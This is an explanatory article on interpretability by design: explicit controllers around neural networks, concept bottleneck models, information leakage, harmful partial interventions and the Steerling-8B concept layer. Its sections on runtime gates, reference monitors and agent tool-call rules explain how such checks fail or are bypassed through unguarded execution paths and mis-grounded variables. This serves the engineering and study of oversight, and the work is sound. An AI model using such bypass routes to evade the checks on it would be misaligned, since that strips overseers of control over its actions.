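# Explicit controllers around opaque models, and how far they make a system interpretable

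## What it means to wrap an opaque model in an explicit controller

Many AI systems combine a neural network with software that a person can read line by line, such as logical rules, a plan or a list of permitted steps, because each makes up for a weakness of the other. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, which training adjusts on examples until the function gives useful outputs. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could report which rules had led to a diagnosis, but rule systems of that kind do not learn from raw images or text. Neural networks can learn from such data, but what they learn is spread across their parameters in a form that people cannot read directly.

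Such a network is an opaque model. The explicit controller is the symbolic or hand-written part that selects, computes or limits what the whole system does. Its readable variables are the named quantities inside it, such as "pedestrian present" or "step 3 done". Interest in such combinations has grown since 2020. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, sorts 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. In about 45 per cent of them, the symbols take part in the running system's decisions.

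### Three designs

In the simplest arrangement, a network turns raw input into named variables, and a readable rule turns the variables into a decision. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, scores a photograph for wing colour and beak shape, then predicts the bird species from those scores.

A symbolic program can also run at the top level and call networks as parts. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, searches an explicit tree of legal moves and uses networks to estimate which branches are worth exploring. The logic prover NLProlog similarly writes out each proof step with named predicates, while a network scores how similar two terms are within the step.

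Other engineers let the network make the decision but limit the actions it can take. A monitor or a set of rules inspects each proposed action and allows, changes or blocks it. In runtime assurance, for example, a verified backup takes over from a neural flight controller when safety requires it. Written rules that check the tool calls of a language-model agent follow the same idea. The readable variables in these systems describe the limits and need not play any part in how the network arrived at its proposal.

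### The claim of interpretability by construction

Defenders of these designs say that people can read such a system because of how engineers built it, without a separate tool to decode it afterwards. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) make this claim in software engineering terms in *Beyond Monolithic Models*. They propose "symbolic seams", which are checkpoints between a system's learned components. At each seam, a component passes on a typed boundary object, a data record with declared fields, types and ranges. The seam checks the record against a numbered version of the rules and writes a decision trace with that version number and the evidence. Their example is an office assistant that starts workflows for employees. When the company adds an approval rule, engineers issue a new version of the rules and retest the seam without changing the language model. A seam makes the declared interface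 checkable, but Schuler and colleagues list the faithfulness of the traces among the problems still open.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, say an auditable system needs three capacities: verification (a proof that it keeps a given rule), traceability (a log of the reasoning behind a decision) and correction (a way to repair behaviour without full retraining). They argue that symbolic components turn the black box into a "glass box". But for systems in which a network feeds concepts to a rule, they rate only traceability and correction high. They rate verification low because nobody can guarantee that the network will recognise a concept, such as a red wing, in every light.

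*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) describes "symbolic wrapping" for robots. In one version, a language model translates a request into a formal planning problem and a conventional solver works out the steps. If the model invents an impossible goal, the solver finds no plan and the error never reaches the robot. An operator can also read and revise the plan before the arm moves, and could catch an achievable goal that nobody asked for, which the solver would accept. A second agent, built on the same language-model framework, then converts the plan into calls to the motion software, so opaque computation occurs both before and after the readable plan.

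Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues against training the best available network and explaining it later, first because the explanation comes too late. By the time an outside tool has reconstructed what the network did, the network has already produced its output, which in an agent may be a payment or a movement. Yang therefore asks for checkpoints inside the computation that people can understand without a decoding tool and that later steps depend on, so that changing a checkpoint changes what follows. In a system that handles refunds, the refund amount could be a checkpoint that people can inspect and change before any money is sent. Yang does not ask for the whole network to be readable. Large networks represent far more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap, and requiring one concept per direction would destroy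 most of that capacity.

A further objection is that explanations made after training may not be faithful, meaning that they may not match what actually caused the behaviour. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard training gives no reason to expect that they will. A probe, a small classifier that looks for a concept in a network's internal activity, can detect information that the network never uses. Sparse autoencoders, which break the activity down into a dictionary of features, yield different dictionaries from different random starting points. A language model's final answer depends on the original input as well as on its written reasoning, as *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) points out, so the reasoning may leave out what decided the answer.

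These are good reasons to distrust explanations made after the fact, but they are weaker evidence for built-in ones, because training also shapes named variables and nothing forces a variable to match its name. The robotics paper *Neuro-Symbolic Manipulation Understanding with Enriched Semantic Event Chains* (2026) argues that explanations drawn directly from a robot's symbolic state, without an extra learned explainer, must be faithful to the system's internal reasoning. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) agrees that such an explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation, but says it leaves open how the network produced its symbols. The paper calls neurosymbolic models interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning stays within a manageable size and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts.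 Whether a system meets the second condition has to be tested empirically, because its architecture diagram doesn't show this.

### Explaining an action and bounding it

The phrase "interpretable by construction" often refers to two properties, and a system can have either without the other. One is an explanation, meaning that an auditor can find out from the record why the system acted. The other is a bound, meaning that certain actions cannot happen, whatever the network computes.

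In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, a network proposes steps and the proof checker Lean accepts only valid proofs. This check strictly limits what the system can return but explains almost nothing about the network's choices. As Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) note in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, the system cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma. The bird classifier, by contrast, produces a clear trace for every wrong answer but does not prevent any of them.

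Control engineers usually promise only to bound what a learned controller can do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses the runtime layer to restrict the controller's authority, and expressly not to make the controller verifiable. Engineers can then retrain or swap the network without redoing the safety argument, provided that argument rests on the gate, the check that can refuse or replace an action. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes this advantage but warns that a natural and widely used way of certifying gates violates the conditions the advantage depends on.

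Both promises appear in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, a proposal for drug factories by Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026). When a factory finds a contaminated raw material, regulations prescribe an investigation with a fixed order of steps. In one step, a language model classifies the problem as minor, major or critical. Software checks that the answer is one of these words and that "critical" leads to a notice to the regulator. The design makes it impossible to skip an approval, but the model can still choose the wrong severity. The process record faithfully shows why the classification took place at that point and whether the formal rules held, but not why the model chose "minor". To explain that choice, an auditor has only the model's own rationale, which Rombach and colleagues regard as a reconstruction that may differ from the computation.

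### Four tests and a warehouse robot

An auditor can find out which promise holds for a given system by asking four questions. Does the variable represent what its name implies? Does anything else affect the output? If someone sets the variable by hand, does the behaviour change as the name implies? Does the controller limit the action in practice?

An invented warehouse robot that carries pallets along an aisle shows how each answer can turn out badly. One network uses the camera image to set the variable "path clear" to true or false. Another network steers and chooses the speed. A one-line rule stops the robot whenever "path clear" is false. The log records the variable and the rule's command ten times a second, so a normal log contains two kinds of line, "path clear, go" and "path not clear, stop". The failures described next produce only these same two kinds of line.

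The meaning of a variable depends on its grounding, the link between its name and what makes it true in the world. Suppose that every blocked aisle in the training pictures contained a worker in a high-visibility vest. The network may have learned to detect vests. When a visitor in a grey coat steps out, the "path clear" variable stays true and the robot hits the visitor. The log records "path clear, go", and the rule worked as intended. *PL-Guard* (2026), which applies probabilistic logic to the safety of language-model answers, reports a real error of this kind, in which the inference was consistent with the facts supplied to it, but the step that supplied them had missed a privacy risk.

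A variable's name can also be accurate but incomplete. Leakage occurs when a variable carries information that its name doesn't describe and the system uses that information to produce the output. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable called "sports" that also encodes gender.

Side channels are routes from input to output that bypass the readable variables. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) formally rules them out by requiring predictions to depend on the input only through the named concepts. The output must have the form *g*(*c*(*x*)), where *c*(*x*) is the concept values of an input *x*, so any two inputs with the same concept values must receive the same output. Madsen and colleagues allow part of a prediction to come from outside the concepts, as long as the concepts account for a set share of it and the system reports the rest.

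The warehouse robot fails even the lenient version because its steering network receives the camera image directly. When the aisle is empty and "path clear" is correctly true, a reflection on the wet floor can still alter the network's output and steer the robot into a rack. The log would contain "path clear, go", which is accurate but omits the cause of the turn, because the reflection affected the steering without changing the variable.

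An intervention means setting a readable variable by hand to see whether behaviour changes as the variable's name implies. Madsen and colleagues make this measurable by requiring the explanation to predict the change in the output before anyone intervenes. The prediction Δ̂ must fall within a chosen tolerance ξ of the observed change Δ (|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ). They also require that training covered the altered state, since a network's response to a state not seen in training reveals little about how it normally works.

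Suppose a software update has moved the robot's stopping function to a laser sensor on the bumper. The old rule still writes to the log but no longer connects to the brakes. Nobody notices for months, because the camera and laser detect the same people and the robot stops whenever the log shows "path not clear, stop". Then an operator sets "path clear" to false to hold the robot while a colleague repairs a shelf further along. The log shows "path not clear, stop", but the robot drives on. The months of agreement between the log and the robot's behaviour had shown only a correlation. Even a successful intervention would not have proved that the variable's name was right, because the "sports" variable that also encodes gender can respond to changes exactly as predicted.

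The question about bounds comes from computer security, where a reference monitor is a mechanism that allows or denies every access that matters. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) restates the classic requirements: nobody can bypass the mechanism or tamper with it, and it is small or structured enough for people to evaluate. Writing rules down does not guarantee these properties. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which specifies the checks that a high-risk AI action should pass before execution, assumes that the deployment excludes other execution paths. In the warehouse, a fleet-management program that could command the motors directly would defeat the stop rule.

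The bound can fail even without a bypass because, as Marra and colleagues observe, such guarantees rest on assumptions about perception and the environment. Suppose the robot's variable is now well grounded and its rule is connected to the brakes. The camera detects a person at 3 metres, and the robot travels at 2 metres per second. Engineers tested it without a load, when it slows by 2 metres per second every second and needs 1 metre to stop. With a full pallet on a wet floor, it slows by only 0.5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance, the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, is then 4 metres. If a worker steps into the aisle 3 metres ahead, the variable turns false at once and the rule sends its command, which the log records as "path not clear, stop", but the robot still reaches the worker at 1 metre per second.

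## Image classifiers that must decide through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models are a simple test of interpretability by construction, because every decision has to pass through named variables. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built them for two tasks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One model grades arthritis from a knee x-ray using ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The other classifies birds into 200 species using 112 yes-or-no concepts. The 11,788 bird photographs come from CUB, a public collection that most later studies of these models also use.

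### From image to concepts to answer

The model consists of two networks in sequence. The encoder *g* turns an image *x* into a list of concept scores, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*). The head *f* computes the answer from this list alone, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). In the bird model, the head is a single linear layer. For each species, it multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results. A person can look up which concepts raised the total for "crow".

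Training requires images with two kinds of label, the true concepts *c* and the true answer *y*. It adjusts the networks to reduce a loss, a number that grows as predictions move away from the labels. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using a concept loss *L*<sub>C</sub> and an answer loss *L*<sub>Y</sub>:

- In independent training, the encoder minimises *L*<sub>C</sub>(*g*(*x*), *c*) and the head separately minimises *L*<sub>Y</sub>(*f*(*c*), *y*), so the head learns from the true concept labels.
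- In sequential training, the encoder comes first and learns in the same way. The head then minimises *L*<sub>Y</sub>(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*), so it learns from the encoder's actual scores.
- In joint training, both networks minimise *L*<sub>Y</sub>(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + *λL*<sub>C</sub>(*g*(*x*), *c*) together. The number *λ* sets how much the concepts count, and at *λ* = 0 the model is an ordinary network.

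On the x-rays, all three versions did slightly better than an ordinary network. On the birds, the ordinary network misclassified 17.5 per cent of the photographs, the joint model 19.9 per cent, and the other two about 24 per cent. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training is at a disadvantage because the head learns from perfect concept labels but has to work with imperfect predictions. Joint training does better because the answer loss can also reshape the concept scores.

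The scores can be hard or soft. A hard score is 0 or 1, usually obtained by rounding the encoder's probability at 0.5. A soft score is that probability itself, such as 0.8, or the corresponding logit, which is an unbounded number.

Named scores also allow interventions. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can set that score to "absent", and the head recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues took high concept accuracy as a sign that such corrections would work, but cautioned that a skewed set of test images could hide spurious correlations. Their own bird labels carry this risk because they used a majority vote to clean up noisy annotations. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow received the label "black wings". An encoder could therefore score "black wings" correctly by detecting a crow's beak, even in a photograph where the wings aren't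 visible.

### Extra information in a correct score

A concept score can also be correct and still reveal more about the class than whether the concept is present. Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, and every bird in the photographs has black wings. The encoder scores "black wings" at 0.6 for every crow and 0.9 for every raven. Concept accuracy is 100 per cent, because any score above 0.5 counts as "present". But a head that predicts "raven" whenever the score exceeds 0.75 will also classify every bird correctly. The record lists black wings as present for both species, so someone checking it cannot tell why the predictions differ.

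An intervention exposes this problem, called leakage. If a birdwatcher confirms that a crow's wings are black by raising the score from 0.6 to 1, the head changes its answer to "raven". Leakage differs from a reasoning shortcut, in which a symbol takes on a wrong meaning altogether, because the score still tracks black wings.

Joint training favors this outcome. With the usual logarithmic loss, a score of 0.6 for a concept that is present adds −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, to the concept loss. Koh and colleagues weighted the concept loss by *λ* = 0.01 for the birds, which reduces that contribution to about 0.005. A head that cannot separate two equally common species has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Giving crows a lower score so that the head can tell them from the other species therefore reduces the total loss.

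Sequential training removes that incentive because the encoder never receives the species label, so *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* expects less leakage. But the head can still use any differences that happen to be in the scores. If crows' wings look a little greyer in photographs, their scores may be lower, and the head can learn to use that difference. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones.

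Rounding helps more, since 0.6 and 0.9 both become 1. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which rounded scores still leaked, although less. A rounded score can carry extra information only by being wrong, for example if the encoder misses black wings mostly on crows. Combining rounded scores with independent training is safest, because a head trained on true concept labels cannot learn to use the encoder's mistakes.

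### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about *y*, and the mutual information *I*(*a*; *y*) is the amount by which knowing *a* reduces it. Their concepts-task score compares what the predicted concept reveals about the answer with what the true concept reveals:

CTL<sub>*i*</sub> = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*<sub>*i*</sub>; *y*)/*H*(*y*) − *I*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>; *y*)/*H*(*y*))

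With equal numbers of crows and ravens, the uncertainty about the species is 1 bit. Knowing the true concept doesn't reduce it, since all the birds have black wings. Knowing whether the score is 0.6 or 0.9 removes all of it, so CTL is 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum.

Their interconcept score does the same for pairs of concepts. It is positive when the score for "black wings" reveals more about the score for "large" than black wings really reveal about size:

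ICL<sub>*ij*</sub> = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*<sub>*i*</sub>; *ĉ*<sub>*j*</sub>)/√(*H*(*ĉ*<sub>*i*</sub>)*H*(*ĉ*<sub>*j*</sub>)) − *I*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>; *c*<sub>*j*</sub>)/√(*H*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>)*H*(*c*<sub>*j*</sub>)))

Makonnen and colleagues instead treat all the concepts together and measure *I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*), the information the predicted concepts add about the answer once the true ones are known. They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then comparing the losses. They tested mainly on artificial data, where they could set the amount of leakage.

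Parisini and colleagues first demonstrated the effect on a task with only two concepts, where the answer is "yes" if either concept is true (*y* = *c*₁ OR *c*₂). A hard, independently trained model scored the first concept close to 0 or 1, apart from a cluster of uncertain cases near 0.5. In a joint model with *λ* = 1, the scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and with the answer. At *λ* = 0.01, the scores were distributed more like the answer than like the concept. Yet the hard model and the *λ* = 1 model had essentially the same concept accuracy. When the researchers replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the hard model improved with each replacement and the leakier models did worse.

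On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, two joint models, one with *λ* = 0.1 and the other with *λ* = 0.01, both reached 100 per cent accuracy on the concepts and on the task. Parisini and colleagues then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The first model's task accuracy did not change, but the second's fell by 67 points, to about 33 per cent. The second model's concept predictions had all been correct when rounded, so the intervention removed only the differences between the predictions and their rounded values. Most of the model's task accuracy had depended on those differences.

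Across eight datasets, the accuracy that models lost in this way had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with the concepts-task score and 0.41 to 0.86 with the interconcept score. The correlation with the concepts-task score was statistically significant on all eight. Both correlations were weakest on photographs of skin lesions, the only medical images in the set. The concepts-task score's correlation of 0.49 there accounts for about a quarter of the variation, so the score is a useful warning but a poor substitute for trying the interventions.

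The same experiments identify four causes of leakage, including a low *λ*, concept scores that can carry more information than their concepts need, and a head that is too simple. Raising *λ* never eliminated leakage, and values above about 10 often spoiled training. For yes-or-no concepts, logits leaked more than probabilities. An overly simple head caused leakage in seven of nine comparisons, because the encoder then has to distort the concept scores to supply what the head cannot compute.

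The remaining cause is an incomplete set of concepts, which increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Parisini and colleagues illustrate it with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept records. If the encoder mixes signs of spread into the score for tumour grade, a clinician who corrects the grade also changes the information about spread that the model uses to recommend treatment.

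### Giving each concept more room

Some designers deliberately give the concepts extra capacity. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) replaces each concept's single score with a vector. For every image, the encoder produces two vectors per concept, *ĉ*<sup>+</sup> for "present" and *ĉ*<sup>−</sup> for "absent", and a probability *p̂* that the concept is present. The head receives the mixture *p̂ĉ*<sup>+</sup> + (1 − *p̂*)*ĉ*<sup>−</sup>. If the model gives a concept a probability of 0.1 and an expert knows it is present, the expert sets *p̂* to 1. The head then receives *ĉ*<sup>+</sup> alone instead of a mixture that is nine-tenths *ĉ*<sup>−</sup>. Training includes random corrections of this kind so that the head learns to respond to them.

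These models often match the accuracy of ordinary networks. A user can read each concept's probability, but the head works with the vectors. With vectors of 16 numbers, a common size, the 112 bird concepts give the head 1,792 numbers. The user sees only a summary of these, in 112 probabilities. The training loss requires each concept's two vectors to reveal whether the concept is present, but does not limit what else they contain. As Parisini and colleagues point out, the consequence was visible in the original experiments, where removing up to 90 per cent of the bird concepts left accuracy almost unchanged. The models' accuracy therefore did not depend mainly on the concepts that were removed.

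A stronger concept loss does not fix this leakage. It made the probabilities cleaner, but the vectors then carried more information about other concepts. Interventions do not reveal the problem, because a concept embedding model can leak heavily and still respond well to corrections. On the birds and one artificial dataset, Parisini and colleagues found that the vector an intervention would select was more informative about the answer than the one it would discard. This may explain the good response, since a correction could improve the answer partly by selecting the more informative vector, regardless of which concept the vector is named for.

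### Penalising everything but the concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training loss, which requires each internal number *z*<sub>*j*</sub> to contain everything about concept *c*<sub>*j*</sub> but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the extreme case, *z*<sub>*j*</sub> could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

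Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a term that reduces *I*(*Z*<sub>*j*</sub>; *X* | *C*<sub>*j*</sub>), the information about the image that *z*<sub>*j*</sub> carries beyond its concept. In practice, a function predicts *z*<sub>*j*</sub> from the concept label alone, and training penalises the squared distance between this prediction and the encoder's output. For a yes-or-no concept, the predictions are fixed at +3 and −3. Crows and ravens with black wings both have the target +3, so training penalises any difference between their scores, and a weight *γ* sets the strength of the penalty. Users can also enter these targets when they intervene on a concept. Ordinary models that use logits have no exact number for "true", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the observed scores.

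To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some attributes from the concept list and measured how much information about them a model's internal numbers contained. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with the strictest minimal one. "Leakage" is the percentage of uncertainty about the withheld, task-related attributes that the internal numbers remove, beyond what the true concepts remove.

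| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Coloured shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

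On the two sets of artificial pictures, the penalty removed all measurable leakage, but accuracy collapsed. Two other designs, which pass only rounded concepts to the head, also scored between 24 and 30 per cent on these pictures. Evidently the concepts alone cannot support higher accuracy, and the ordinary model's near-perfect results came mostly from information outside the named concepts. Almudévar and colleagues therefore do not count the lower accuracy as a defect. On the everyday photographs, however, the strictest setting lowered accuracy by three points and removed hardly any leakage, so the penalty is least effective on the kind of image that people would want to use it for.

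Interventions improved more clearly. In ordinary models, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error. Minimal models with a low or medium *γ* gained the most from corrections, except on the animal dataset, where little information leaked and all the methods performed alike.

### The case for some leakage

The accuracy figures in the table can also support the opposite conclusion. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a strict bottleneck makes these models useless for most real tasks. A concept set is complete if the image adds almost no information about the answer once the concepts are known, or *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0. Real concept sets are rarely complete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. A model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise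 reptiles unless the missing information reaches the head another way.

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on concept embedding models, calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both require each concept's representation to divide into a part *C̄*<sub>*i*</sub> that an intervention changes and a remainder *R*<sub>*i*</sub>. Sufficiency means the remainders together supply the information about the answer that the concepts lack: *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*). Localisation means the part an intervention changes holds what the concept contributes to the answer: *I*(*Y*; *C̄*<sub>*i*</sub> | *R*<sub>*i*</sub>, *Ĉ*<sub>−*i*</sub>) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*<sub>*i*</sub> | *C*<sub>−*i*</sub>), where −*i* stands for all the other concepts.

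To encourage such leakage, training adds a term *L*<sub>int</sub>, the model's loss when true values replace all its concept scores. If an intervention leaves the head with exactly *C* and *R*, and the head is flexible enough, the lowest achievable loss is *H*(*Y* | *C*, *R*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*). Training cannot change *H*(*Y* | *C*), so it can lower this minimum only by increasing *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*), the information about *Y* that the remainders add to the concepts. This connects the loss to sufficiency.

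No comparable proof covers localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it emerges because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept where the intervention puts it is simpler than storing it again elsewhere. In a supporting experiment, *L*<sub>int</sub> was applied to 22 internal units of an ordinary network as if they were concept scores, without training them to predict the concepts. The units still came to track the concepts, giving a photograph with the concept a higher value than one without it about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

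The main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. It compared a strict, independently trained model with a hybrid whose head also receives 500 unnamed numbers from the encoder, a side channel that Espinosa Zarlenga counts as a form of leakage. With *L*<sub>int</sub>, the hybrid identified 73.31 per cent of the birds correctly and the strict model 47.61 per cent. Their concept scores were about equally good, ranking photographs correctly 93.65 and 93.90 per cent of the time, respectively. The hybrid also gained more from interventions overall.

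Espinosa Zarlenga then looked at the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The hybrid and strict models shared 4.31 of them on average, nearly as many as two strict models trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without *L*<sub>int</sub>, the hybrid shared only 2.01 with the strict model. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the hybrid shouldn't count as interpretable if the strict model does.

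None of these measures captures how much of the output the named concepts explain. A ranking score would be perfect for the encoder that gives 0.6 to crows and 0.9 to ravens, as long as birds without black wings score lower than both. The five largest of 522 weights reveal little about the combined effect of 500 unnamed inputs, and the gap of almost 26 points in accuracy suggests that this effect is large. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that common measures may miss such things and asks critics to name a criterion that experiments could refute. One such criterion is the requirement in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that inputs with the same concept values receive the same output, which the hybrid is designed to violate. Another, from Madsen and colleagues, is that the concepts must account for a set share of each prediction.

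Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that even a strict model cannot fully explain its predictions if its concepts are incomplete. But a strict model's 22 concepts do account for its answer, including a wrong one, even though they may not explain why a bird is a raven. The paper also sets aside spurious cues, such as a background that happens to go with a species, as a problem of neural networks in general. The problem is general, but a strict bottleneck would limit how such cues can reach the answer, and 500 unnamed inputs remove that limit.

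The practical argument is stronger. A user who mainly wants correct answers and a way to contribute expert knowledge is better off with the hybrid, provided corrections reliably help.

### Correcting some of the concepts

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, tested that proviso in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026). They prove that correcting a concept can make the prediction worse by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds to any desired precision.

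The proof rests on a small example. The true answer is *Y* = *C* + *bU*, where *C* is a named concept, *U* is an unnamed factor, both are 0 or 1, and *b* is a large number, say 10. The side channel stores *Z*, which is 0 if *U* equals the predicted concept *Ĉ* and 1 otherwise. The head can recover *U* from *Z* and *Ĉ*. Suppose *C* = 1 and *U* = 0, so the true answer is 1, but the encoder wrongly predicts *Ĉ* = 0. Then *Z* = 0, and the head correctly computes *U* = 0 and outputs 0, an error of 1. When a user corrects the concept to 1, *Z* stays at 0, so the head computes *U* = 1 and outputs 1 + 10 = 11, an error of 10.

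The theorem rules out any guarantee from the two conditions, but it contradicts the earlier paper less than it may seem. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the representations alone can ensure useful interventions, because their usefulness also depends on the head. Training with *L*<sub>int</sub> would also penalise the head in the example, because that head fails once the only named concept is correct.

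With many concepts, however, *L*<sub>int</sub> covers only the state in which all of them are correct, and few users will verify 50 concepts for one image. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 increased the average loss by 0.0198 without *L*<sub>int</sub> and reduced it by 0.0019 with it, as expected from Espinosa Zarlenga's argument. Even with *L*<sub>int</sub>, 91.2 per cent of the orders passed through at least one state in which the loss was higher than before any correction.

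This percentage makes the harm sound worse than it is, because Verghese and colleagues counted any increase above 10<sup>−8</sup> as harmful. The largest increase along the way averaged 0.0054, which lowers the probability that the model assigns to the correct species by about half a per cent of its value. These sets were drawn from the collection's 312 annotations, several of which Espinosa Zarlenga describes as noisy, so the labels may cause some of the harm. But the figures are averages over all the test photographs, so they can hide large errors on a few of them.

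As a remedy, Verghese and colleagues also propose a further loss that takes a random set of corrected concepts, corrects one more and penalises any increase in the answer loss. Together with *L*<sub>int</sub>, it cut the average largest increase to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent. Harm was also more common when the named concepts explained less of the task, which is also when leakage is more useful. A user who corrects three concepts and stops will therefore probably help, or at least do little damage, but can't be sure of this for a particular image.

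## Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer

Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, is a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Its design is much like that of the hybrid bird classifier, which fed 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers into a single linear layer. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes it as the first model that can trace any token (a word or piece of a word) it generates to concepts people understand. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, it was still the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

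### From text to concepts

The technical report by Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs explains how the model works. During training, the model sees text with some tokens hidden and learns to fill them in. It then generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. For each position, a transformer, the standard network design for language models, turns the surrounding text into a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state, *h*. An ordinary model converts *h* directly into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

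*h* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

The first part, *k̂*, comes from 33,732 supervised concepts, which had names before training began. Each has a fixed vector *K*<sub>*i*</sub> and an activation *k*<sub>*i*</sub> between 0 and 1 that depends on the text, and *k̂* is the sum of the *k*<sub>*i*</sub>*K*<sub>*i*</sub>. The second part, *û*, works the same way for 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model forms on its own. To keep the result short enough to read, the sums include only the 32 strongest supervised and 128 strongest discovered concepts at each position. The residual *ε* is *h* minus both parts.

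The supervised concepts were generated automatically. A language model tagged 44 million passages with short phrases, software grouped similar tags, and the language model named each group. A smaller network then labelled the 11 billion passages of the training text. To check the names, Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. People recognised a concept in 55 per cent of responses and found the words incoherent in 17 per cent. In a second round with 34 concepts, people rated the automatic names higher than names written by other participants (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). These results support the names as descriptions of the labelled text, but Madsen and colleagues did not test what the model's own variables respond to.

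### One score as a sum

The score of a token *y* is the dot product of *h* with a vector *W*<sub>*y*</sub> that belongs to the token. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so the score splits in the same way as *h*:

ℓ<sub>*y*</sub> = Σ*k*<sub>*i*</sub>(*K*<sub>*i*</sub>·*W*<sub>*y*</sub>) + Σ*u*<sub>*j*</sub>(*U*<sub>*j*</sub>·*W*<sub>*y*</sub>) + *ε*·*W*<sub>*y*</sub>

Here *u*<sub>*j*</sub> and *U*<sub>*j*</sub> are the activations and vectors of the discovered concepts. Suppose a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model has to complete "You may want to". The two supervised concepts in the table exist in Steerling-8B, but the numbers are invented.

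| Term | Activation | "diversify" | "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing and Capital Markets | 0.9 | 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 |
| Risk and Danger | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4 |
| A discovered concept | 0.5 | 0.5 × 3.6 = 1.8 | 0.5 × 3.8 = 1.9 |
| Residual | – | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total score | – | 4.5 | 4.3 |

The model ranks "diversify" first, and the table shows how much each term added to its score. Every number comes directly from the model, so none has to be estimated.

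The sum would be just as exact if the concepts were meaningless. If engineers replaced all the concept vectors with random ones, the residual would make up the difference and the totals would still be 4.5 and 4.3. In ordinary use, the three parts add back up to *h*, so the layer doesn't change the output. The layer affects the model during training, which randomly blanks out part of the residual and sometimes replaces the predicted concepts with the correct labels. Both measures push the model to rely on concepts.

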